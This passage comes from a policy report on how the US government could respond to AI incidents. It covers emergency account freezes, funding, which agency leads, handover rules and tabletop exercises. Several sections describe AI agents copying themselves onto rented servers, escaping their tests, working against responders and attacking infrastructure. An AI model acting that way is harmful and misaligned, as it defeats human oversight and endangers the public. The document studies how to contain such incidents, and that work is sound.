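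For that case, Congress could authorize a narrow emergency order. The order might let the lead agency make a provider freeze a particular account and preserve its contents for 72 hours, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. Freezing an account does less damage than deleting it and keeps the evidence. The agency should have to check what else the account runs before it acts. The 72-hour limit is a guess, but some limit seems essential because officials would be acting on incomplete information against a company that had done nothing wrong.

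Organisations under attack can do part of the containment themselves. In early December 2026, CISA issued guidance on defending against intrusions by AI agents and called for faster containment (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A victim can block an agent from its own systems without anyone's permission, but the agent can still attack others.

### Warnings, foreign governments and the end of an incident

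Federal agencies need no new law to warn the public. They can publish what they know, and FEMA runs a national system that sends alerts to mobile phones. Deciding what to tell people is harder. People can respond to a flood warning by moving to higher ground, but most could do nothing about a warning that an AI agent may have copied itself. The first warnings should usually go to hospitals, utilities and other AI developers, who can check their systems. A public alert makes sense once people need to take a precaution, such as ignoring fake emergency calls.

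The lead agency in an AI incident should be able to speak publicly before the developer is ready to, unlike federal responders in most cyber incidents, because the developer's customers and competitors may also be in danger. The agency doesn't need a statute to do this if it learned the facts lawfully, although it may have to leave out trade secrets.

Copies of a model can cross borders in minutes. A 1986 treaty requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify other countries that the radiation could affect. Nothing similar exists for AI, so an American official who found a copy on a server in another country would have to rely on police cooperation, that country's cyber agency or the cloud company itself. The annex could at least list contacts in the countries with the most data centers and specify who would call them.

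The lead agency can end its own response to an incident at any time, but it cannot stop the developer from restarting the model, even if federal experts think the fault is still there. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies verify and strengthen their containment before letting agents resume work, but the company judges whether it has done enough. A law that allowed shutdown orders would therefore need a rule for lifting them. Without one, a company might regain control after a week with the cause unexplained, or lose a product for a year because no official wanted to lift the order.

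### Who would pay?

Most AI incidents would cost the government little more than staff time. A large one could require hundreds of specialists and help for hospitals or local governments whose computers had failed. The four plausible sources of money suit incidents of quite different sizes.

A Stafford Act declaration would release the most money. The Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An AI incident fits that definition poorly, though President Trump did approve major disaster declarations for COVID-19. The definition of an emergency is much wider, covering almost any occasion when states need federal help to save lives or protect property. Spending on one emergency is capped at $5 million unless the President finds that more is needed, in which case he must report to Congress. The larger problem is that the money mainly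 helps states and communities that are already suffering, so it would probably come too late to pay for the search for a copied model on the first night.

Reimbursement between agencies is available immediately and would work for small incidents. A department with a large budget can absorb the cost, but a small technical office could run out of money in days.

The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is the closest existing source of money. Congress created it in November 2021 with $100 million. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can make the money available by declaring a significant incident, after consulting the National Cyber Director. The Secretary must find that the incident has happened or is imminent, and that other resources are probably insufficient. The incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy,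 public health or a few other national interests. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

CISA can then use the fund to help public bodies and private companies find intruders, analyse malicious code and repair or replace their systems. The help is voluntary, as *Senate Report 117-257* stresses, so the fund gives CISA no access to a company that refuses help.

Many control incidents might qualify for the fund. It uses the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which includes violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. An AI agent could break all of these without hacking anyone. The test of national harm would rightly exclude minor cases such as the false police tip. But most of the activities that Congress listed concern repairing and defending computer systems, so it is less clear that CISA could spend the money on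 studying a model's behaviour.

Only the Secretary can make the declaration, which could delay the response to an incident at night or on a weekend. Congress partly solved this by letting the Secretary arrange help in advance, including standby contracts with private incident responders. CISA could use the same provision to keep AI specialists on call. If 40 contractors each cost $3,000 a day, the total would be $120,000 a day, and $20 million would pay for more than five months of work. The same sum would cover little of the cost if several hospital networks needed new equipment.

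The fund's legal authority also expires in November 2028, and Congress authorised $20 million a year for it only until that September, according to the U.S. Code. Its income comes only from Congress and other federal agencies, so a developer that caused an incident would not pay into it.

A fund like the one for oil spills would fix that. Frontier developers would pay a small levy, responders could draw on the money immediately, and the government would later bill whoever was responsible. If annual sales were $200 billion, a levy of 0.01 percent would raise $20 million a year.

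Deciding whom to bill is much harder. For an oil spill, Congress named the owner or operator of the ship. With an AI agent, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third given it the task. It seems fairest to bill the operator if it ignored obvious limits, and the developer if the model did something no customer could have foreseen. The choice is harder still when a model is stolen. Making its developer pay for the damage would encourage better security, but it would also punish the victim of a crime, perhaps one committed by a foreign intelligence service. If nobody can be billed, as with a model that anyone may download, the fund would have to pay, as the oil fund does when no one can trace a spill to its source.

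Companies might hide incidents to avoid the bill. Oil law removes the cap on a company's liability if it fails to report a spill, and an AI fund could copy that rule. All of this requires Congress. DHS can already set up standby contracts under the existing cyber fund, which looks like the most useful step until Congress acts.

### Annex, directive, order or statute

| Form | What it can do | What it cannot do | Main weakness |
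| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident annex | Set out tasks, contacts and handovers | Create powers or provide money | Goes out of date easily |
| Presidential directive | Tell federal agencies who leads | Give agencies new powers over companies | The people who need it may never see it |
| Executive order | Do the same in public | Add powers that no statute supports | The next President can revoke it |
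| Statute | Create powers, penalties, funding and liability | Change quickly | May take years to pass and put into effect |

An annex is the quickest to start, because agencies already have the authority to write one. But planners can't use an annex to settle a dispute over who leads, because only the White House can do that.

The president could assign the lead by directive or by executive order. The Justice Department advised in 2000 that the two can have the same legal force. The practical difference is publicity. The government must normally publish executive orders in the Federal Register, whereas few people could read Presidential Policy Directive 44 for its first six years. An order is better for naming the lead because companies, states and foreign governments need to know whom to call. A classified directive could still contain the few details that would help an attacker.

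The lead would need a statute to demand records, order a shutdown, freeze a cloud account, impose a levy or recover costs. Congress has several proposals. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would set up a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill in November proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

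A review board would be valuable, but it would do its work after an emergency. Of these bills, the Kill Switch Act comes closest to giving responders something they could use during one. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Passing a law may not be enough either. The cyber reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 was still unfinished in November 2026. SC Media reported that CISA missed its legal deadline and that a DHS shutdown added to the delay. The Kill Switch Act would also leave it to CISA to decide whom the law covers. That is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but Congress should add a simple default until the rule is ready, such as covering every developer already subject to California's reporting duty.

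An executive order, an annex and a statute work best together. The President could name the lead and create a duty officer by executive order within weeks. The agencies could then write a short annex on how to carry out the order while Congress worked on the missing powers. Waiting for the statute before doing the rest would delay solutions to the easier problems.

### The review of the existing plans

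An AI annex would join a set of plans that the government is rethinking. In *Executive Order 14239* (2025), signed on March 18, 2025, President Trump directed the national security adviser to review federal policy on preparedness and response within 240 days, or by mid-November. The order listed documents going back to the Reagan administration, including Bush's 2003 directive on managing domestic incidents, Obama's 2011 directive on preparedness, and Directive 44.

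The 2011 directive matters most for an annex because it created the planning system that FEMA's incident annexes belong to. Replacing it could leave them without a parent document. Trump also described the Emergency Support Functions as part of a "bureaucratic and complicated" set of overlapping categories and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. The White House does not appear to have published replacements for the directives by early December 2026.

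The order does not change the powers Congress has given to agencies. The Coast Guard could still direct an oil cleanup without any framework or annex. But an AI lead with no statute behind its role would depend entirely on documents that the White House can withdraw.

Trump also asked for a strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late, in June 2026. It rejects the "all-hazards" approach, in which the government prepares one general system for every kind of emergency, as having "reached the limit of its utility". The administration wants to rank risks in a National Risk Register and put its effort where the return is highest.

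This could help or hurt an AI annex. A government that plans for particular risks has more reason to write a plan for AI. But the White House also wants simpler plans, and wants risk estimates based on realistic assessments, not "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Some officials would surely put a runaway AI in that category. Supporters of an annex would do better to start with real incidents, namely the Hugging Face break-in and the other escapes of summer 2026. They can also point out that the strategy reserves the federal role for events that no state can manage alone or no company can coordinate independently, a description that fits a model spreading across several cloud companies better than it fits most floods.

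FEMA's future is uncertain too. On May 7, 2026, a council Trump appointed to review the agency approved its final report. The members thought it was "time to close the chapter on FEMA" and replace it with a leaner agency, CBS News reported. States would lead in disasters, and the federal government would support them. The council also recommended standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). An AI annex could use those standards.

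The council's funding proposals would make the Stafford Act less useful for AI incidents. Higher thresholds could mean about 16 fewer major disaster declarations a year, according to Mattson's *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes*. FEMA would become the "payer of last resort", so the government would have to exhaust other federal programs first. For rebuilding, states would receive a payment within 30 days based on measurements such as wind speed or flood depth. No equivalent measurement exists for an AI incident, and one would be difficult to devise because the damage depends so much on which organisations used the system.

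None of the council's recommendations are policy yet. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reported that at least half of them need action by Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch could make some changes alone, including to how FEMA judges requests for major disaster declarations. It also notes that the council wanted to phase in its reforms over two to three years.

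Planners can write the annex before all this finishes. To make it survive a reorganisation, they can cite the order that names the lead and the statutes each agency relies on, and refer to FEMA's structures as little as possible. They could also attach the annex to the national cyber plan. In its draft of that plan, CISA (2024) acknowledged that some issues need more specific planning and promised further documents. Attaching the annex there would be convenient for break-ins by AI agents but would fit other AI emergencies poorly.

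### The case against an AI annex

Some people would say that the government has enough plans, since agencies already deal with outbreaks and power cuts whatever the cause. Another annex could add an agency to a response that already involves many, and cause more disputes about who is in charge.

This is mostly right about the consequences, and it is a good reason to keep the annex short. The annex should cover only the work on the AI system itself, which nobody is assigned now, and leave other work, such as providing hospital beds and delivering fuel, to the existing leads.

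A more serious objection is that AI changes quickly. An annex written in 2024 would have barely covered agents that break out of their tests, and one written today may be just as dated by 2028. The ageing national cyber plan of 2016 shows the risk.

But some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. The rule for choosing the lead in a nuclear accident has barely changed since the 1980s, while the instruments for measuring radiation have improved a great deal. An AI annex could set out who decides, who pays and who calls whom, and leave the technical methods to separate guidance that CISA or NIST can revise every few months. The annex could also expire after two years unless the lead agency renewed it, because the embarrassment of an expired plan might be enough to get someone to update it.

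The sociologist Lee Clarke criticised this kind of planning in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. He studied plans for events such as nuclear war and huge oil spills, which organisations had little experience of and little hope of controlling. He called these plans "fantasy documents" and argued that their main use was to persuade the public that somebody competent was in charge. They could do harm by making a dangerous activity look safer than it was.

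The history of oil spills supports him. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the pipeline company that was supposed to respond first had promised to reach a spill within about five hours. When the spill happened, its equipment barge was out of service and took more than twelve hours to arrive. Congress then required better plans, yet BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there, among the animals to protect, and named a wildlife expert who had died years before. Evidently someone had copied text from a plan for colder waters, and no regulator had read it carefully enough to object.

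An AI annex could easily have the same problem. It might assign an agency to "locate and disable all copies" of a model when nobody knows how to do that reliably. Developers could then cite the annex as proof that the risk was under control.

Clarke's argument is a strong reason to distrust an untested plan, but it doesn't show that having no plan is safer. The Coast Guard would have had to respond to the Exxon Valdez even without a plan. The annex should be easy to check. It should name the contractors on call, state how many people they can send by morning, and list the tasks that nobody can yet perform. The lead agency could also test it without warning, as coordinators do with oil companies. An official could call each frontier developer's emergency number on a Sunday night, ask for an engineer who can shut down a running agent, and publish how long it took to reach one.

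## Which agency should lead in an AI incident?

CISA is the best available agency to lead when an AI system is acting outside its operator's limits and has reached other people's computers. It is also a sensible default when the cause is unknown and no other agency is clearly responsible. But the FBI is better placed to lead the response to a stolen model, HHS to a disease outbreak, and the Energy Department to a power failure. Choosing CISA is a fairly close call, because the agency is short of staff and knows less about advanced AI than the Commerce Department's AI center does.

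### What the job requires

A lead agency needs legal authority, people who understand AI models, and staff on duty on nights and weekends. It needs access to classified information, since a foreign intelligence service may be involved. It also needs good working relations with frontier developers, and enough independence to tell the public things developers would rather keep quiet.

A lead agency can borrow some of what it lacks. The Coast Guard borrowed scientists from the Energy Department during Deepwater Horizon, and an agency with few security clearances can ask another for cleared staff. But an agency can't borrow an operations center when an incident starts at 2 a.m., and legal authority usually stays with the agency that Congress gave it to. Having an operations center and legal authority should therefore count most in choosing the lead agency.

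Legal authority is a weaker basis for choosing among the candidate agencies than it should be, because none of them has a general power to make a private developer switch off a model. Their narrower powers would help in only some incidents.

Independence matters because an agency responsible for an industry's success may be slow to declare an emergency that would hurt that industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

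### The candidates

The staff and budget figures in the table are rounded and mostly date from 2025. Cuts and new hiring have probably changed some of them since.

| Candidate | Staff and money | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | About 2,400 staff in late 2025, down from 3,400; about $3 billion a year | Works day and night and already helps private victims | Short of staff, especially AI specialists |
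| FBI | About 38,000 staff; about $11 billion a year | Can get warrants, and has offices across the country and abroad | Companies may fear prosecution |
| Commerce Department's AI center | $10–20 million in fiscal 2025 | Tests frontier models and knows their developers | Very small, and partly there to promote American AI |
| NSA | Secret | Excellent cyber skills and foreign intelligence | Part of the Defense Department, with a limited role inside the United States |
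| Energy Department | 17 national laboratories; about $50 billion a year | Scientists with clearances and very large computers | Rarely handles incidents at private technology companies |
| FEMA | About 23,000 staff in mid-2025; over $20 billion a year for disaster relief | Knows how to run a large emergency | Little expertise in AI or computer security |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | About 1,850 staff in early 2025, before a planned cut of over 40 percent | Sees intelligence from every agency | No response teams and no power over companies |
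| White House coordinator | The National Cyber Director's office has under 100 staff and about $20 million a year | Can settle disputes between departments | Too few people to run operations |
| New agency | Nothing yet | Congress could design it for the job | Would take years to build |

CISA's biggest advantage is that it already does a similar job for victims of cyberattacks. It has also practised with AI companies. Its partnership with industry held two AI exercises in 2024, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir took part in the first exercise, along with the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CISA used the results to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents.

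The strongest rival to CISA is the Commerce Department's AI center. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name. NIST describes the center as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Its staff test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so they would probably understand a misbehaving model faster than anyone at CISA.

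But CAISSI is very small. Egan and colleagues proposed raising its budget to $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 staff, and even their detailed staffing plan has no separate item for a duty desk. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and an employee works perhaps 35 of them after leave and training. Two seats would take about ten people and cost about $3.4 million a year at the proposal's assumed $342,000 per employee. Congress could easily afford this, but the center would still have little experience with emergencies.

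Giving CAISI the lead might also reduce its access to unreleased models. Developers let its staff test models before release under voluntary agreements, which they can end. Egan and colleagues mention one developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government test for weapons risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Companies would have more reason to be careful with a center that ran emergency responses and might one day order shutdowns. CAISI would also have a conflict of interest. NIST wants it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and in an incident that crossed borders, the same officials might be asking those governments for help.

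The FBI has the people, the legal tools and a network of offices in American embassies, so it is the obvious lead when the main task is to catch someone. But when a model malfunctions, there may be no crime to investigate and no basis for a warrant. A developer that suspects its own engineers were careless may also want to consult a lawyer before speaking to the FBI.

The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have the best access to secrets. The Director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which plans to work with frontier developers throughout its review (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). His office is therefore a serious candidate to lead. But its normal job is to coordinate and analyse intelligence, and it has no engineers to send to a data center. Americans also have good reasons to keep intelligence agencies away from domestic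 emergencies. In the 1970s a Senate committee revealed that the NSA had secretly collected Americans' telegrams for decades. Both agencies should support the response without leading it.

The Energy Department would be a valuable source of scientists, particularly for classified work, but its laboratories are also building AI systems for research. FEMA should coordinate help for people who lose power, water or medical care. But it struggled badly when President Trump had it lead the COVID-19 response, and it would know even less about a runaway AI agent than about a pandemic.

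Unlike any agency, a White House coordinator can settle disputes between cabinet departments, and presidents have repeatedly turned to one. But a small staff can't take calls all night, examine computer records and brief governors at the same time, so a coordinator works best settling disputes while an agency under the coordinator runs operations.

Creating a new agency is the best long-term alternative. Egan and colleagues point to aviation, where several agencies and the military shared responsibility until the government created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. The divided system had led to bureaucratic conflict and weak enforcement. A new AI agency could combine CAISSI's expertise with an operations center and proper legal powers. But it would be little help in the next few years. DHS opened in 2003 and was still confused about its roles during Hurricane Katrina two years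 later.

### What others have proposed

Egan and colleagues do not choose an agency to run the response to an AI incident. They want the government to make CAISI its "interagency lead for AI risks", but the work they describe is mostly testing models, analysing risks and advising other agencies. For emergencies, they want CISA to lead regular exercises and update its response playbooks with help from CAISI and AI companies.

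They also propose a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. They model it on the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly, not only in a crisis. Such a group could prepare decisions in advance and hear disputes between agencies, but a committee is poorly suited to running an operation hour by hour.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a dedicated unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. It also recommends regular drills, government auditors stationed inside AI companies, and at least one hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. In one of its scenarios, worried employees see that their company is losing control of its research but do not know whom in government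 to call. This is a good reason to let employees, not only companies, use the hotline.

The unit would fit fairly easily inside CISA, where it would have an operations center from the start. Wasil and colleagues also suggest CISA or the AI Safety Institute as possible hosts for another of their proposals, regular interviews with frontier developers' employees. The risk is that CISA's managers would move the unit's staff to ordinary cyberattacks whenever they were busy. Congress could prevent this by giving the unit its own budget.

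The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published the clearest case for CISA. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes CISA as the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but notes that it has no clear power to direct other parts of government. Andrew Faulhaber, who wrote the paper, recommends a more authoritative lead such as CISA. He also wants a physical operations center where CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department, the military, intelligence agencies and state officials would work together, because a severe attack could disrupt phones and email.

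Faulhaber writes about cyberattacks, so his argument applies best to AI agents that break into computers and is weaker for an AI-assisted outbreak or a stolen model. That is one reason to assign the lead agency by type of emergency.

### A draft assignment

Under the assignment proposed below, the lead agency would coordinate the federal response and set its priorities. The FBI would keep control of criminal investigations, and every agency would keep its own legal powers. An incident that stays inside one company and has clearly stopped would need no federal lead, only a report to CISA.

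| Emergency | Lead | Main supporting agencies | Strongest alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control incident that reaches outside systems | CISA | CAISSI, FBI, NSA, Energy Department laboratories, State Department | CAISSI |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | CISA | FBI, intelligence agencies, CAISSI | FBI |
| AI-assisted disease outbreak | HHS | FBI, CAISSI, FEMA | FEMA |
| Theft of a highly capable model | FBI | NSA, CISA, CAISSI, Commerce Department's export control office | NSA |
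| AI failure inside one critical service | Department responsible for that service | CISA, CAISSI | CISA |
| Same model failing in several services | CISA | Departments responsible for the services, CAISSI, FEMA | White House coordinator |
| Unknown cause | Usual lead for the affected service, or CISA if there is none or several | FBI, CAISSI | White House coordinator |

In a control incident, the first job is to find and stop activity on computers that belong to many owners. CISA has more experience working with those owners than CAISI does. The best argument for putting CAISI in charge is that CISA might misunderstand the model and choose the wrong way to contain it. To reduce that risk, CAISI should have a specialist on call every night, and CISA should have to consult that person before recommending a large shutdown.

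Choosing a lead is harder for an AI-assisted cyberattack, because the FBI and CISA now have equal standing in cyber incidents. Making CISA the lead would let it decide, for example, whether stopping an attack matters more than watching the attacker. The FBI might object that CISA would ruin investigations, so the FBI should be able to appeal to a named White House official, who would have two hours to answer. If the official did not answer in time, the agencies would stop the attack, since delay usually hurts the victims more than the case.

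HHS is a much easier choice for an outbreak, because it already leads the medical response. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND exercise on AI-assisted biological risk. The resulting proposals included better disease surveillance, early warning systems, monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence work. Health and intelligence agencies already do most of this. FEMA is the main alternative because a severe outbreak affects far more than hospitals, but HHS can use FEMA's money and staff without giving up the lead.

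If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the FBI can search for the thief, seize equipment and ask foreign police for help. The case for the NSA is that the thief may well be a foreign government, and the copy may already be on a server that no police force will act against. Wasil and colleagues argue that the government has few options once someone has copied a powerful model's weights. If a foreign government has them, the important decisions are about diplomacy, sanctions and secret operations. The President makes those decisions, and changing the lead agency would not make them easier.

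If a hospital's or power company's AI system fails, the federal department that knows that service should lead. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might notice sooner than the department that the same product was failing elsewhere, so the department should have to tell CISA which model was involved. Once several services are failing, no single department can set priorities among them. A White House coordinator could, but would need time to assemble a team, so CISA should lead until that team is ready.

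### Handing over the lead

Officials will often learn something during an incident that changes their view of it. An apparent control incident may turn out to be an attack, or a strange hospital failure may be the work of an AI agent. If the lead changed with every new theory, companies and states would soon stop knowing whom to call. Four rules would help:

1. The lead changes when the main remaining work changes. A new suspicion about the cause is not enough.
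2. The heads of the two agencies agree on the time of the handover. If they cannot agree, the named White House official decides within four hours, and the old lead stays in charge until then.
3. The old lead gives the new one a written list of unfinished tasks, contracts and promises to companies. Its staff stay for at least another 24 hours.
4. The emergency phone number stays the same, and the two agencies announce the change together.

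These rules are meant to prevent confusion like that after FEMA's takeover of the COVID-19 response, and to avoid the nuclear annex's gap on returning the lead role to the NRC.

CISA should not hand over the lead to an agency in charge of recovery until CAISSI and the developer have explained in writing why they think the threat has gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from removing the threat itself. If responders relax containment too early, the incident could start again, for instance from dormant copies on other devices.

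Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, many AI agents might interact too quickly for people to step in, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the rules that pause trading when share prices fall sharply. In an adversarial case, the AI system works against the people trying to stop it, and he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures. The distinction helps responders choose tools, but it should not change which agency leads, because they may not know at first which case they face.

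His three classes of severity are more useful for deciding when the President must step in. CISA could coordinate the mildest measures, such as closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. But no agency head should decide alone to take measures in the next class, such as shutting down parts of national networks, or in the most severe class, such as cutting off power despite catastrophic side effects.

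In a national emergency, the highest of the four proposed trigger levels, a White House coordinator should therefore take over strategy while CISA continues to run operations. Planning for this handover would let CISA, the FBI and the coordinator agree beforehand on who briefs the public and who instructs companies.

### An example: copies in several states and abroad

Suppose a California developer discovers at 1 a.m. on a Sunday that copies of one of its AI agents are running on rented servers. Three cloud companies own the servers, which are in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and two foreign countries. The copies are still active, but nobody has reported harm. The table compares a plausible response today with one under the draft assignment. The times are guesses.

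| Time since discovery | Today | Under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hour | The developer stops the original agent. Its managers discuss which federal office to tell. | The developer stops the original agent and calls CISA's duty officer, who declares an emergency. |
| 2 hours | The developer sends a report to the Super Intelligence Force and rings someone it knows at CAISSI. | The FBI, CAISSI and the NSA join a call with the developer. CISA contacts the cloud companies. |
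| 4 hours | The developer asks the cloud companies to suspend the accounts. One agrees, and two want proof. | Two cloud companies freeze the accounts and save their contents. The third wants a court order. |
| 6 hours | Someone calls the FBI, which tells CISA. | A senior official has confirmed the emergency. CISA has reached the cyber agencies of both foreign countries. |
| 12 hours | CISA and the FBI ask the developer for the same records separately. | One team has the developer's records and a list of other places to search. |
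| 24 hours | The White House asks for a briefing, and officials discuss who should lead. | CISA has warned other developers and cloud companies. One foreign copy is still running. |
| 3 days | A Unified Coordination Group meets. | Police abroad have seized the last known copy. CISA prepares to hand over the lead. |

A response today could go better than this. A well-prepared developer might call CISA first, and the FBI and CISA have worked together on many intrusions. The Force's leaders have also warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan reported, so the developer would have a strong reason to report quickly. But a good outcome depends on people making the right decisions without instructions. The three-day delay before a coordination group meets matches the delay in the SolarWinds response.

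The draft would mostly save time in the first twelve hours. A cloud company can reasonably suspect a trick when an unfamiliar AI developer calls, but a call from CISA through a number it already knows is easier to trust. The developer would also have to explain the incident only once.

Neither column gives a good way to deal with the third cloud company. If the agent paid for its servers with a valid account, investigators may have no evidence of a crime to show a judge. Until Congress creates an emergency power to freeze accounts, CISA could ask the large cloud companies to agree in advance on what proof they need to freeze one.

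The search may also miss copies that nobody knows about. The Future Society notes that no US agency can verify what is running on the most powerful AI chips. CISA would rely on the developer, the cloud companies and foreign officials to look carefully and report honestly.

Now suppose that, 30 hours after the discovery, investigators find that an outsider had been directing the agent. Under the federal definition, this was never a control incident. It looks more like theft, for which the FBI would lead. CISA still keeps the lead while the FBI looks for the outsider, because one copy is running and the main job is to stop it. CISA hands the lead to the FBI on the third day, after the seizure abroad and after CAISSI and the developer have written down why they think no active copies remain. By then the main job is to find the outsider. CISA's engineers keep checking for new activity under the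 FBI's lead.

### Checking the draft against exercises

RAND, a research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to a much worse version of this problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security.

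The exercise opened with a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If a runaway AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both. This strongly supports a default that works when the attacker is unknown. It also shows why CISA should not decide how the government responds to a foreign country.

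Participants suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These actions made sense whoever was responsible for the incident. Under the draft, CISA could begin coordinating the civilian work on the first day, while the Defense Department protected its own systems.

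The second half of the exercise would probably overwhelm CISA. Participants wanted to shut down particular machines across the country, but doubted that the government knew which ones were vulnerable or could coordinate with all the companies involved. They also wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly, and noted that most of the people who could do this work for private companies. The draft could bring in CAISI and the national laboratories, but together they might still have too few specialists for an emergency of this size.

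In one of the four exercises, participants also pointed out that AI agents might have compromised the telecommunications network. CISA would then struggle to reach its supporting agencies. It already lacked adequate backup communications during the SolarWinds response. Faulhaber's shared operations center would help. The agencies should choose the building now and agree to send people there if they lose contact.

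All four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing would be useful. CISA could exchange technical warnings through such a channel, but the State Department and the White House would have to set it up and decide what to say. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. A lead agency would have to settle this disagreement before advising the public.

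These exercises are weak evidence about who should lead. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and the participants played cabinet officials, so the White House was in charge from the start. Smith and colleagues recorded what participants said they wanted but did not measure whether one arrangement worked faster than another.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. An American version would be a good test of a lead agency's independence, because a department that had paid for a model, or told other agencies to buy it, might be reluctant to recommend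 switching it off.

RAND plans to repeat its American scenario with more detailed options for the participants. It could have CISA lead one group and a White House coordinator lead another, then measure how long each group took to freeze the first cloud account and how often companies received conflicting instructions.
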